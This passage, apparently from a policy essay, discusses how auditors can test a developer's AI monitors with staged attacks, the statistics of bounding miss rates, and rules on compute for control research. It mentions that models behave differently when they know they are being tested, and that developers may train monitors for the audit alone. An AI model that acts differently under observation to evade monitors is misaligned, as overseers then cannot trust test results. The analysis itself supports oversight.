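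The auditor would need many tests to show that the developer's monitors rarely miss an attack. If it stages 100 representative attacks and the monitors catch them all, it can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than about 3 percent of such attacks. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in a thousand, it would have to stage about 3,000 attacks, and the monitors would have to catch every one.

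Even then, the staged attacks may not resemble a real one. In earlier work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware that they are being tested. A developer may also train its monitors for the audit and neglect dangers that the audit leaves out, as BP reduced injuries but not leaks.

Tested results are therefore most useful for safeguards, monitoring and security, where an auditor can stage an attack today, but of little use for research on controlling systems that don't exist yet. For that research, requiring a minimum amount of compute may work better, even though companies might relabel other work as safety. This is especially so if evaluators can inspect a random sample of the projects a company counts. Under either rule, failure must have consequences for the developer. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't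 affect development decisions. A regulator could make the findings matter by keeping a model off the market until it passed.
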